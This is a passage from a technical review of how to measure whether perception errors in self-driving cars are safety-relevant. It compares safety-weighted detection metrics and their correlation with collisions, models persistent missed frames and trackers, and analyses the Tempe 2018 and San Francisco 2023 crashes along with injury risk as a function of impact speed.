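The same perception error can be safety-relevant in one vehicle and not in another, so a count of safety-relevant errors depends on the planner as well as the network. If the follower in the example plans to brake at only 4 m/s², its safe distance behind a stationary car rises from 21 to 35 metres. Reporting a car at 36 metres when it is at 30 now changes the decision, though it didn't before. Reporting a car at 22 metres when it is at 20 no longer does, because this planner brakes at either distance.

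The effect of a detection error also depends on the tracker, which most systems use to link detections of the same object from frame to frame. Liao and colleagues note that missing an object in one of several consecutive frames has no consequence if the tracker is still following the object. In the simulated vehicle that Schreier and colleagues used, the planner received only objects that the tracker had followed for four consecutive frames, so a phantom lasting one frame could not cause braking.

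The error count also depends on the test rules, and Hoss's checklist includes several that affect these cases. A car labelled as a truck can count as a true positive with the wrong class, or as a false negative for cars plus a false positive for trucks. The nuScenes tracking task accepts a match only if the classes agree, so this usually harmless mistake adds two errors to the score. A tester can count or ignore a single missed frame in the middle of a track. The tester must also choose whether to timestamp the system's output when the measurement is taken or when the planner receives it. Only the second choice accounts for slow computation, and at 50 km/h a car travels 2.8 metres during a 0.2-second delay.

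Some benchmark rules exclude dangerous misses from the count. nuScenes scores objects only up to 40 or 50 metres away, depending on the class. That suits its city streets, but in the example above, a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h needs a safe distance of 66 metres to a stationary car. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), which uses the benchmark, notes that it also excludes objects that returned no lidar or radar signal. A pedestrian in the lane whom both sensors failed to register would therefore not count as a miss.

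Hoss also points out that a true positive can be unsafe if the object's estimated speed is wrong, and that a false negative can be safe if the object is far enough away. A safety metric therefore has to count some true positives as errors and leave out some false negatives.

### The nuScenes Detection Score

The score that nuScenes uses to rank detectors is a partial correction. The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) gives half its weight to mAP, with matches decided by the distance between box centres and averaged over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. The other half measures how accurate the matched boxes are:

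NDS = (1/10) × [ 5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, e)) ]

The sum covers five average errors e, in position, size, heading, speed and attributes such as whether a car is parked. For instance, an average speed error of 0.3 m/s adds 0.07 to the score, out of a possible 0.1, and an error of 1 m/s or more adds nothing. NDS reflects some unsafe true positives, but within its range limits it gives the same weight to a car on a collision course and a car parked behind a fence.

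### Comparing plans

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, directly measure how detection errors change the plan. They run a planner twice on the same scene, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and calculate how much the two plans differ.

Their planner is a neural network that learned from 1.2 million recorded car trajectories in nuScenes. Its input is the map and the objects from the last two seconds. Its output is a set of probability maps, one for every quarter of a second up to four seconds ahead, which give the probability that the vehicle will be in each 0.3-metre square of the road around it. The metric, planning KL-divergence (PKL), adds up the differences between the maps:

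PKL = Σ_t D( P_t ‖ Q_t ), where D( P ‖ Q ) = Σₓ P(x) × ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

P_t is the map for time t given the true objects, Q_t is the map given the detected objects, and x runs over the squares. A perfect detector scores 0, and higher scores are worse.

As a simplified example, suppose the planner can only stop or not stop before a crossing, and would stop with probability 0.9 if it had the true objects. If a detector misses a distant parked car and the probability falls to 0.85, the score D is 0.01. If it misses the pedestrian on the crossing and the probability falls to 0.1, D is 1.76.

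To test the metric, Philion and colleagues removed five vehicles at a time from the true object lists. NDS barely changed with the distance or speed of the removed vehicles, while PKL was worse when they were close or fast. The researchers also showed people scenes in which PKL and the standard metrics differed on which detections were worse, and people agreed with PKL's ranking 79% of the time. This is evidence that PKL matches human intuition about danger, but it doesn't establish that PKL predicts collisions.

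PKL also measures only how much the plan changes, not whether the change is dangerous. If the road is clear and a phantom lowers the probability of driving on from 0.9 to 0.1, D is 1.76, so needless braking gets the same score as running over the missed pedestrian.

*Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (2022) raises a further objection to this kind of measure, and avoids using it, because it assumes that the planner's output has some real randomness. If a planner always returns a single path, two plans that differ by a few centimetres may share no probability, which makes the divergence infinite.

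### Weighting by speed, distance and damage

Volk and colleagues, who first presented their metric in 2020, use explicit rules instead of a learned planner. They start with a conventional score between 0 and 1 that combines the number of errors with the overlap of the matched boxes, and they require closer overlap for nearby objects. They then predict the positions of the vehicle and every real object over a period slightly longer than the vehicle's braking time. If an undetected object comes closer than its RSS distance, they treat it as safety-critical and estimate the impact speed of the possible collision.

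The impact speed and the type of road user give a factor, and the lowest factor in the frame multiplies the score:

| Expected result of the collision | Factor |
|---|---|
| **Almost no effect** | 0.9 |
| **Risk of minor injuries** | 0.75 |
| **Risk of serious injuries** | 0.5 |
| **High probability of death** | 0 |

A further factor lowers the score if the system takes too long to detect an object that has entered the critical zone.

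In one test, the speeds in a KITTI scene were increased so that a collision would occur. The detector found five of the nine objects and reported no false positives, which gave it a precision of 100% and a recall of 56%. Two of the four objects it missed were safety-critical. The safety score was 0 because one of those two was a cyclist whom the collision would probably have killed.

Volk and colleagues then compared three image-based detectors on KITTI recordings and on a simulated motorway:

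| Detector | mAP, KITTI | Safety score, KITTI | mAP, motorway | Safety score, motorway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **YOLOv3** | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| **Faster-RCNN** | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| **RRC** | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

On KITTI, Faster-RCNN scores well above YOLOv3 on mAP but slightly below it on safety score. On the motorway, RRC found only 4% of the objects, the fewest of the three detectors, yet had the highest safety score because, according to Volk and colleagues, it found the most objects that mattered for a collision. The ranking therefore depends on the metric, but this comparison can't establish which ranking is right, because no vehicle used any of these outputs to drive.

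*EPSM* revises this approach. It drops the factor for detection time, which overlaps heavily with the factor for collisions, and it replaces RSS, which it considers less than ideal for deciding relevance in critical situations. Each object instead gets a criticality C between 0 and 1, based mainly on the time to collision (TTC), which is the time until the two paths meet:

C = 1 / (1 + e^(3 × (TTC − 2.5)))

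C is 0.99 at a TTC of 1 second, 0.5 at 2.5 seconds and 0.01 at 4 seconds. Similar formulas cover near misses and vehicles approaching from behind, and the highest value is used. Because pedestrians can change direction at any moment, C is 1 for any pedestrian within about 5 to 6 metres, the distance they could walk in 4 seconds. An object's weight is C multiplied by a severity score from statistical models of real crashes. When the weights are combined, the worst case is counted 16 times and the next worst 4 times, so that one dangerous miss still affects the result when there are many good detections.

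*EPSM* also scores lane detection, because an error about the lane can change which objects matter. It combines the two scores with a formula that stays close to the worse one:

S = 1 − [ ( (1 − S_obj)⁵ + (1 − S_lane)⁵ ) / 2 ]^(1/5)

An object score of 0.9 and a lane score of 0.3 give a combined score of 0.39, below their ordinary average of 0.6. A final step lowers the combined score if a missed object is inside a wrongly detected lane, and raises it slightly if the missed object is outside the lane the vehicle will drive in.

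The test used 159 scenarios (4,995 frames) from DeepAccident, a dataset of simulated accidents. In each scenario, the automated vehicle collides with another road user. The mean F1 score for objects was 0.974, while the mean object safety score was 0.697 and the mean combined score was 0.552. The gap between these averages proves little because the scales differ. The combined score's minimum of 0.012 is more informative because it shows that the metric singles out particular frames. But the detections came from statistical sensor models designed to produce errors, and the collisions were already in the dataset, so the experiment could not test whether a low score predicts a crash.

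The verbal grades that accompany such scores should also be read with care. Volk and colleagues grade a score between 0.4 and 0.6 as "good", with a low probability of minor injuries. *EPSM* adapts their scale and keeps the injury description, but changes the grade to "bad".

### Penalising boxes that are too far away

Liao and colleagues take a third approach, which needs no planner or forecast. They require a predicted box to cover the whole object as seen from the vehicle and to be no farther away than the object. They argue that if both conditions hold, the planner will react at least as safely as it would with perfect detection.

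In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), this requirement has become a score called USC, for Uncompromising Spatial Constraints:

USC = IoGT × ADR

IoGT is the share of the true object that the predicted box covers in the vehicle's view. ADR compares the distances of three points, which are the nearest point of the box and its visible left and right corners. For each point it takes the true distance divided by the predicted one, capped at 1, and it combines the three ratios by their geometric mean. (The printed formula has a maximum where its own description calls for this cap.)

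If a truck's rear is 20 metres ahead and the predicted box is the right size but 2 metres too far away, the box looks about 9% smaller than the truck in width and height. IoGT is then about 0.83, ADR about 0.91 and USC 0.75. If the box is 2 metres too close, USC is 1. IoU and centre distance give both errors the same score, although only the first makes the planner overestimate the room ahead.

USC by itself would give full marks to a detector that placed every box directly in front of the vehicle, which would then never move. Liao and colleagues therefore average it over objects and classes to get mAUSC, and combine that with the standard score:

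NDS-USC = ½ × (NDS + mAUSC)

They compared nine detectors on nuScenes and found that two strong ones by the usual metrics, PGD and BEVFusion, did less well on USC.

The same paper shows how much a danger-weighted rule can change a practical conclusion. Liao and colleagues evaluated detectors that use roadside sensors as well as the vehicle's own, replacing ordinary IoU with a version that gives more weight to the part of the object nearest the vehicle. Adding roadside lidar raised mAP from 57.0% to 67.5% under ordinary IoU, but only from 55.1% to 55.8% under the weighted version, because the combined system tended to place boxes slightly too far away. With cameras and lidar together, the cooperative system kept a clear lead, 68.4% to 60.9%.

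### Correlation with collisions

Only closed-loop tests can show whether any of these metrics predicts collisions better than average precision does. Besides the CARLA experiment by Schreier and colleagues, there is a similar comparison that Liao and colleagues report from an earlier simulation study of their own. The table gives the correlation coefficients as absolute values:

| Metric | Driving score, Schreier and colleagues | Collisions, Schreier and colleagues | Collision rate, Liao and colleagues |
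|---|---|---|---|
| **Average precision (AP or mAP)** | 0.805 | 0.903 | 0.699 |
| **NDS** | 0.852 | 0.907 | 0.806 |
| **AP with heading accuracy** | 0.742 | 0.894 | – |
| **Average difference between plans** | 0.784 | 0.770 | – |
| **Difference between plan endpoints** | 0.703 | 0.653 | – |
| **mAUSC** | – | – | 0.814 |
| **NDS-USC** | – | – | 0.925 |

The driving score combines the share of the route completed with deductions for collisions and traffic violations. The two plan differences measure the distance in metres between the path planned from true objects and the path planned from detected ones. Both use the same idea as PKL, which Schreier and colleagues did not test.

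The plan differences predicted collisions less well than plain average precision did. A likely reason is that they average over every frame, so many small, harmless deviations can outweigh the few that lead to a crash. They also score stopping a metre early the same as stopping a metre late. Schreier and colleagues advise against relying on planner-centric metrics alone, and note that no earlier proposal included numbers showing a closer link to driving performance than mAP.

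Sixteen detectors are a small sample. A standard calculation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.74 to 0.97 for the coefficient of 0.903, and 0.44 to 0.92 for the coefficient of 0.770. Even these intervals are too narrow, because the detectors were not 16 independent designs. The difference between AP and NDS on collisions, 0.903 against 0.907, is far too small to show that either metric is better.

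The distance weighting raised AP's correlation with collisions to 0.955 but lowered its correlation with the driving score. Schreier and colleagues explain that this weighting favours defensive vehicles, which collide less often but complete less of the route. The metric that best predicts collisions may therefore be a worse predictor of overall driving performance.

NDS-USC has the best result in the other study, where it accounts for about 86% of the variation in collision rates, compared with 49% for mAP. Most of that improvement comes from combining NDS with mAUSC, since mAUSC alone does hardly better than NDS. The metric's designers ran the test themselves, so an independent replication would be stronger evidence.

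The two studies' scores cannot be combined into one ranking. Average precision scored 0.903 in one study and 0.699 in the other, a difference that must come from the detectors, vehicles and roads, or from how each study defined its measures. A metric that scored 0.955 in one study is therefore not necessarily better than one that scored 0.925 in the other.

A correlation between detection scores and collisions also doesn't show how many collisions a better score would prevent. Liao and colleagues estimate that roadside sensors would cut collisions at an intersection from 5.48 to 2.67 a year. They multiply an assumed correlation of −0.8 by the ratio of the standard deviation of collisions to that of detection scores, and then by the improvement in the score. But their standard deviation for collisions is the chance variation in yearly counts at a single intersection. That variation would exist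 even if every vehicle had the same detector, so it cannot measure how far collisions would fall if detection improved. They acknowledge that the estimate rests on strong assumptions.

Scores that count collisions on recorded data can even favor planners that drive worse. *iPad* (2025), which presents a system that plans directly from camera images, compares 20 saved versions of its network on recorded and closed-loop tests. Versions that did better on the recorded measures of collision and time to collision tended to drive worse in the closed loop. The paper suggests that this happens because the replayed traffic does not react to the vehicle as real drivers would. These measures apply to planners rather than detectors, but PKL also assumes that other road users do not react.

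### When the planner itself is wrong

Any metric that runs a planner inherits the planner's faults. Suppose a planner ignores cyclists because few appeared in its training data. Its plan is the same whether or not the detector finds them, so a detector that misses every cyclist can still get a perfect score. A more accurate detector could score worse if the planner overreacts to objects it should ignore.

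PKL's planner predicted the correct 0.3-metre square for the vehicle's future position only 19% of the time, and its most probable position was on average 1.27 metres from the true one. Philion and colleagues claim only that the planner is "good enough" for its plans to reflect what obviously matters in a scene. It learned from recordings of ordinary driving, so its output is least reliable in the emergencies where a detection error matters most.

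*Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), which proposes another planner-based metric, accepts that scores depend on the planner. It recommends verifying the planner on benchmarks, in simulation or on the road before using it to score perception, and comparing scores only if they come from the same planner. These precautions are workable for a manufacturer choosing a detector for its one planner, although it has to score its detectors again when it updates the planner. They are less useful for a public benchmark, whose users have many different planners.

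Metrics without a planner avoid this problem by relying on assumptions about driving instead. Volk and colleagues' score assumes that RSS distances mark the boundary of danger. USC assumes that a box too close to the vehicle is always safer than one too far away, which is false when the vehicle brakes hard for it with another car close behind. These assumptions are easier to inspect than a neural planner's weights, and a tester can change a braking rate or a response time and check whether the detectors' ranking changes.

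## How errors combine over time

Most of the metrics above score each frame separately and then average the scores. Recall, for example, ignores the order of missed frames, so it does not show how often a detector loses a pedestrian for two seconds rather than a tenth of a second.

### Runs of missed frames

A detector with 90% recall misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames. The probability that it misses her throughout a given run of five frames depends on how correlated the misses are. If they are independent, the probability is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If they are fully correlated, the detector finds her in all five frames or in none, and the probability is 1 in 10.

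Real detectors are likely to be somewhere in between. Two frames a tenth of a second apart show nearly the same scene, so a dark coat or low sun that hid the pedestrian in one will probably hide her in the next. A simple model needs one extra number, a, which is the probability that another miss follows a miss. Five misses in a row then have probability 0.1 × a⁴, and the average run of misses lasts 1 / (1 − a) frames. The table shows the result for one hour at 10 frames a second, with a pedestrian always in view and recall fixed at 90%:

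| a | Average run of misses | Gaps of 0.5 s or more, per hour | Gaps of 2 s or more, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1 (independent)** | 1.1 frames | 0.3 | Practically none |
| **0.5** | 2 frames | 113 | 0.003 |
| **0.9** | 10 frames | 236 | 49 |
| **0.99** | 100 frames | 35 | 30 |

Every row has 3,600 missed frames. Half-second gaps are less frequent in the last row because the misses form fewer, longer runs. Which detector is safest therefore depends on how long a gap the rest of the vehicle can tolerate.

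The three severe misses that Oboril and colleagues found lasted nearly six frames each on average, while independent misses at a 10% rate would average 1.1 frames. This is a little evidence that misses persist, but three cases are too few to estimate *a*, and severe misses may last longer than ordinary ones.

Correlation also weakens the evidence for the recall figure, because repeated frames of one pedestrian are not independent tests. In the model with a = 0.9, an hour of 36,000 frames gives about as much information about recall as 2,100 independent frames would. A test set of single images from different drives cannot be used to measure a. For that, testers need labelled sequences, from which they can report the lengths of the gaps as well as their total.

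### What a tracker fills in

To link detections, a typical tracker estimates each object's position and velocity and predicts where the object will be in the next frame. It corrects the estimate when a matching detection arrives. If none arrives, it can update the estimate from the prediction alone.

Assuming that an undetected object keeps its last known velocity works well for short gaps. If a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s stops at the moment the detector loses her, the tracker's estimate is wrong by 45 centimetres after 0.3 seconds. After two seconds it is wrong by 3 metres, about the width of a lane. A tracker therefore has to delete an object after some time without a detection, or the planner would have to avoid objects that left long ago.

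Suppose the tracker keeps an undetected object for three frames and, like the one in Schreier and colleagues' simulated vehicle, accepts a new object only after four consecutive detections. If the detector misses a pedestrian for three frames, she stays on the planner's object list. If it misses her for four frames, the tracker drops her in the fourth and needs three more frames before it accepts her again, so she is missing from the list for four frames. A ten-frame gap removes her for ten frames.

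If misses are independent and occur at a 10% rate, only one run of misses in 1,000 lasts longer than the three frames this tracker can fill, compared with 73% of runs when a = 0.9. A tracker also can't help with a pedestrian the detector has not yet found, because it has no earlier position to extend.

Testers can score the tracker's output instead of the raw detections, and the safety scores from *EPSM* and from Volk and colleagues both allow this. The tracker's output is closer to what the planner receives, but scoring it still does not measure how the vehicle responds to a sequence of right and wrong outputs.

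### From a confusion matrix to a Markov chain

Badithela and colleagues calculate this for a simple vehicle. Their road has 65 cells, and there may be a pedestrian on the pavement beside cell 57. The car must stop in cell 56 if, and only if, there is one, and must not stop in any earlier cell. At each step, the network labels the pavement as containing a pedestrian, another object or nothing, with these probabilities:

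| | True: pedestrian | True: other object | True: empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Output: pedestrian** | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| **Output: other object** | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| **Output: empty** | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

The controller treats each label as true. If the label is "empty", the car accelerates towards its maximum speed. If it is "other object", the car slows to 1 cell per step and stays at that speed. If it is "pedestrian", the car follows a plan for stopping in cell 56. Speed can change by at most 1 per step.

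These rules define a Markov chain, which is a model that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Here the state is the car's cell and speed, for a fixed true content x of the pavement. For every state s and label y, the researchers look up the next state s′ that the controller would produce. The probability of moving from s to s′ is the sum over all labels that lead there:

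P(s → s′) = Σ_y C(y, x)

C(y, x) is the entry in the confusion matrix for output y and truth x. Multiplying these probabilities along a path gives the path's probability, and adding up the probabilities of all paths that meet a requirement gives the probability that the car meets it. For a large chain, a program called a probabilistic model checker does the addition.

One case is simple enough to do by hand. A car that starts in cell 1 at speed 10 can just stop in cell 56 if it slows at every step, because 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55. It has to slow nine times to reach speed 1 and once more to stop. In the first nine steps, a pedestrian mislabelled as another object still makes the car slow down, so either label will do, and their combined probability is 12/15. In the last step, only "pedestrian" makes the car stop. The probability of stopping is

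(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 = 0.134 × 0.667 ≈ 0.09

The paper prints 0.895, evidently with a misplaced decimal point, since the product cannot be larger than its last factor.

A misclassification rate counts "other object" as an error just like "empty", even though "other object" slows the car. If it did not, all ten labels would have to be "pedestrian" for the car to stop, and the probability of a successful stop would fall from 9% to (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7%.

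Badithela and colleagues also vary precision and recall for a car with a maximum speed of 5. Higher recall with lower precision makes the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but also more likely to stop when there is none. In their formulas, a network with 90% recall and 60% precision reports a pedestrian in 30% of the steps when nobody is there. With 60% recall and 90% precision, it does so in about 3% of them. They conclude that maximising either precision or recall alone cannot satisfy all the requirements. They do not show that every combination fails, and the conflict would disappear with perfect precision and recall.

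### When labels repeat

The calculation multiplies the probabilities of successive labels, so it assumes that errors in successive steps are independent. A confusion matrix cannot support this assumption because it does not record the order of errors.

To see how much the assumption matters, suppose that the network repeats its previous label with some fixed probability and otherwise draws a new label from the matrix. Its long-run confusion matrix is then the same whatever that probability is, but the results for a real pedestrian are very different:

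| Probability of repeating the last label | Car starting at speed 10 stops in cell 56 | Four "empty" labels in a row |
|---|---|---|
| **0 (independent)** | 9% | 0.2% |
| **0.5** | 26% | 4% |
| **1 (one label throughout)** | 67% | 20% |

Assuming that labels are independent from one step to the next makes the fast car look worse than it would with correlated labels, because that car needs a suitable label at every one of ten steps. The same assumption makes a slow car look better. Badithela and colleagues explain that a slow car can recover from errors because it would need several "empty" labels in a row to gain much speed, which is improbable. Such a run is no longer improbable if labels tend to repeat.

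A real vehicle is usually more like the slow car in this respect. It can make up for a single missed frame by braking slightly harder in the next, so the main danger is a long run of misses. Assuming that misses are independent makes such runs look extremely rare.

Engineers can fix the method by including the previous label in the state. With three classes, this increases the number of free entries in the matrix from six to 18, and engineers would have to estimate them from labelled sequences. They would also need to let the errors depend on distance, because in the published example the network is as likely to miss the pedestrian from the cell beside her as from 50 cells away. The example also has no tracker, and its pedestrian never moves. Badithela and colleagues leave moving and reacting road users to future work.

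Contracts are another way to connect components to requirements. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool for combining contracts, each of which lists what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. A detector's contract could, for example, guarantee that it never misses a pedestrian within 40 metres for more than three frames in a row. Engineers could then check whether that guarantee is enough for the planner. Such a contract would directly limit how long errors persist, but a neural network can rarely guarantee anything absolutely, and a contract of this kind does not include the probability that the guarantee fails.

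### Tempe, March 2018

The fatal 2018 crash in which the software kept relabelling a pedestrian happened in Tempe, Arizona, and it shows how changing labels can undo the work of a tracker. On the night of 18 March, a test vehicle running Uber's driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes this sequence from the vehicle's data:

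| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| **5.6** | Vehicle | None |
| **5.2** | Other | Stationary |
| **4.2** | Vehicle | Stationary |
| **3.9** | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| **3.8 to 2.7** | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| **2.6** | Bicycle | Stationary |
| **2.5** | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
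| **1.5** | Other | Stationary, partly in the vehicle's path |
| **1.2** | Bicycle | In the vehicle's lane |

Radar first detected the woman, and lidar supplied the later labels. The software predicted an object's path from its label and tracking history, but it discarded the history each time the label changed. The woman was walking across the road throughout, but after each new label the software treated her as a new object with no past motion. It treated any object labeled "other" as stationary. When it kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" long enough to predict movement, it expected her to travel along the lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would.

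The vehicle was travelling at about 72 km/h. Based on the speeds NTSB lists, it was about 48 metres from the point of impact 2.5 seconds before the crash. Braking within the software's limits, it needed about 42 metres to stop. A correct prediction at that moment would therefore have left just enough room to stop, if the software had acted on it almost immediately.

Uber's software detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when stopping in time required harder braking than its limits allowed. Uber had also programmed a one-second wait before emergency braking, to avoid violent reactions to false alarms. After the wait, the software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because it was not designed to brake at maximum just to make a crash less severe. The vehicle hit the woman at 63 km/h.

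If the reference label was "pedestrian", every frame from the first detection to the impact 5.6 seconds later would have counted as a misclassification. At 10 frames a second, that is 56 of the about 11,400 frames in the 19 minutes of automated driving before the crash. Even with only one object to label per frame, those errors would add just 0.5 percentage points to the misclassification rate for the drive. A detection score that ignored class could have included no misses in those 5.6 seconds, since the system continued to track her until the crash.

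The rate would also have been the same if the software had labelled her "bicycle" in all 56 frames, but it would then have kept her history, including her movement across the lanes. It might still have predicted that she would follow the road, as a bicycle usually does, so the crash might still have happened. However, evidence against that prediction would have accumulated.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away, began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact, and avoided her. But Uber had also removed the one-second wait and accounted for people crossing outside crosswalks, and the new version classified her correctly, so the simulation does not show how much keeping the history contributed.

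The NTSB named the human operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system, rather than the tracking fault, as the probable cause. The operator was looking at her phone. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment and oversight of operators among the contributing factors. Scores for the perception network do not measure the operator's monitoring or Uber's safety management.

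### San Francisco, October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman on a crossing in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The driverless car's perception system labelled her correctly for most of the encounter. Cruise (2024) filed an investigation report with California's utilities regulator, including a partly redacted technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy it had hired.

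Cruise's car first detected and correctly classified the pedestrian 38.3 seconds before hitting her. It also tracked the Nissan, which struck her in the neighbouring lane about 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. The software predicted paths for the pedestrian and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility when planning the car's own path.

Within a second of the Nissan's impact, classification and tracking became intermittent. The woman landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before the car reached her. Exponent calculated that this was also the last moment when a braking command could have prevented contact. The software sent its first braking command 0.25 seconds before contact, in response to occupied space ahead rather than a recognised pedestrian, and the car hit her at 30 km/h. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver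 would probably not have avoided this collision either.

The software next misjudged where the collision had occurred. It located impacts using the object's track from immediately before contact. The relevant lidar sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the neighbouring lane, and the track did not match her real position. The software would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person, but it classified this one as a side collision and pulled over.

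The car first stopped about 1.8 seconds after contact, but it started moving again less than a tenth of a second later and dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 12 km/h. A mislabelled lane edge on the map contributed to this. The car was already in the outermost lane, and the pull-over manoeuvre should have allowed it to stay there. It came to its final stop 8.8 seconds after contact, after a mismatch between the wheel speeds triggered a separate fault response. Exponent found that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

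The misclassification rate for this pedestrian up to the moment of contact would have been low. Even if every label after the Nissan hit her had been wrong, the errors would cover only 2.9 of 38.3 seconds, or about 8%. The actual share was lower because the last correct classification came about 0.3 seconds before contact.

Exponent found that those few errors, in which the software classified the woman only intermittently, also did not contribute to the car dragging her, because the software responded to every object other than a motor vehicle or large object as it would to a pedestrian. Its inaccurate tracking of her position did contribute, but a misclassification rate does not measure position. After contact, the software neither classified nor tracked her, although her feet and lower legs were visible to one camera until the car stopped. A test would count those frames as misses only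 if its reference labels included a person underneath the vehicle.

The timing of the position error also mattered more than its duration. A planner that receives a wrong position in one frame can usually correct its path in the next. Here the software chose a manoeuvre lasting several seconds based on the track at the moment of impact, and no later detection of the woman corrected that choice.

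## How a perception error becomes an injury

A late detection leaves the vehicle less distance to brake, so it hits at a higher speed. Simple mechanics gives the impact speed. Injury risk at that speed is estimated from crash records, and published estimates for the same impact differ by a factor of two or three.

### Lost braking distance

A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a needs a distance of v² / (2a) to stop. Suppose a pedestrian steps out exactly that far ahead. If the car brakes at once, it stops just short of her. If perception reports her t seconds late, the car covers a distance of v × t at full speed and has only v² / (2a) − v × t left for braking. Braking over a distance x lowers the square of the speed by 2 × a × x, so

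(impact speed)² = v² − 2a × ( v² / (2a) − v × t ) = 2 × a × v × t

impact speed = √(2 × a × v × t)

This holds until t reaches v / (2a). By then the car has covered the whole distance and hits her at its original speed v, as it would if it had never detected her.

A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 8 m/s² stops in 12 metres. If it has just enough room to stop before reaching a person, braking half a second late means hitting her at 38 km/h. Even one missed frame at 10 frames a second leads to an impact at 17 km/h. At 30 km/h the braking distance is only 4.3 metres, so a half-second delay uses up nearly all of it and the car hits her at 29 km/h. Impact speed rises with the square root of the delay, so the first tenth of a second adds more speed than any later one.

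Here t is only the unexpected part of the delay, because a planner can allow for a fixed delay, such as a tracker's wait for several detections in a row, by slowing the car where someone might step into the road.

The example also assumes the worst timing. If the pedestrian is visible from 30 metres away, a car travelling at 50 km/h has 1.3 seconds to spare before it must brake, so a half-second delay does no harm. If she steps out 7 metres ahead, the car hits her at 32 km/h even with perfect perception, and a delay of 0.2 seconds raises that to 40 km/h. The error accounts only for the additional harm caused by the extra 8 km/h.

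Position errors work in a similar way. If perception keeps placing an obstacle 2 metres too far away and the planner brakes at the last possible moment, the car needs 2 more metres to stop and hits the obstacle at √(2 × 8 × 2) = 5.7 m/s, or about 20 km/h, whether it started at 50 or 100 km/h. Most planners keep a larger margin, and the error often shrinks as the car gets closer.

When other road users move, simulation has to replace the formula. In *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) add position errors to a model of the vehicle's driving behaviour, run it in traffic scenarios, and measure severity by collision speed. They then work backwards from an acceptable severity to the largest allowable position error. They also treat a wrong class as a position or speed error, because the planner predicts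 a truck's path differently from a car's.

Late braking can still prevent much of the injury. In the Tempe crash, the car was still about 24 metres away when Uber's software detected the emergency. Full braking at 8 m/s² from that moment would have cut the impact speed from 63 km/h to about 14 km/h, ignoring the time brakes take to build up force. Either outcome would be counted as one collision.

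### From impact speed to injury risk

To fit an injury risk curve, researchers need crashes with known impact speeds and injuries. *Injury risk curves to guide safe speed limits on Swedish roads* (Lubbe, Jeppsson and colleagues, 2024) describes one major source, the German In-Depth Accident Study (GIDAS), which covers about 1,000 crashes a year in each of two areas, around Dresden and Hanover. When the police report an injury, a team goes to the scene and records up to 3,500 details, which analysts later use to reconstruct the speeds.

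Researchers often fit the curve by logistic regression:

P(v) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b₀ + b₁ × v)))

P(v) is the probability of the injury at impact speed v. Researchers choose the values of b₀ and b₁ that make the injury outcomes in the data most probable. Each extra km/h multiplies the odds of injury by the same factor, e^b₁. Researchers can add terms for age or vehicle type.

*Impact speed and a pedestrian's risk of severe injury or death* used this method to estimate the average risk for a pedestrian hit by a car or light truck in the United States in 2007–2009. Its results, converted from miles per hour, are:

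| Probability | Impact speed for an injury of AIS 4 or above | Impact speed for death |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 28 km/h | 39 km/h |
| **25%** | 40 km/h | 52 km/h |
| **50%** | 53 km/h | 65 km/h |
| **75%** | 66 km/h | 77 km/h |
| **90%** | 77 km/h | 88 km/h |

Interpolating between these points gives approximate risks for the braking example:

| Car's speed | Pedestrian steps out at | Delay | Impact speed | Risk of AIS 4 or above |
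|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50 km/h** | 12 m | 0.1 s | 17 km/h | Below 10% |
| **50 km/h** | 12 m | 0.5 s | 38 km/h | 22% |
| **50 km/h** | 12 m | 0.9 s or more | 50 km/h | 43% |
| **30 km/h** | 4.3 m | 0.5 s | 29 km/h | 12% |
| **30 km/h** | 12 m | 0.5 s | No impact | 0% |

In each of the three rows with a half-second delay, the classifier misses five frames at 10 frames a second, with the same true label and the same wrong output. The risk of a severe injury is 22% in one row, 12% in another and zero in the third. For the car at 50 km/h, each extra tenth of a second of delay between 0.3 and 0.8 seconds adds about five or six percentage points to the risk.

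### Pedestrians, cyclists and car occupants

The risk also depends on what the car hits. For people in cars, the best predictor of injury is usually delta-v, the change in a vehicle's velocity during the crash. Jurewicz, Sobhani and colleagues (2015), in *Proposed vehicle impact speed*, estimate it from the conservation of momentum, assuming that the vehicles do not bounce apart:

Δv = m₁ / (m₁ + m₂) × √( v₁² + v₂² − 2 × v₁ × v₂ × cos φ )

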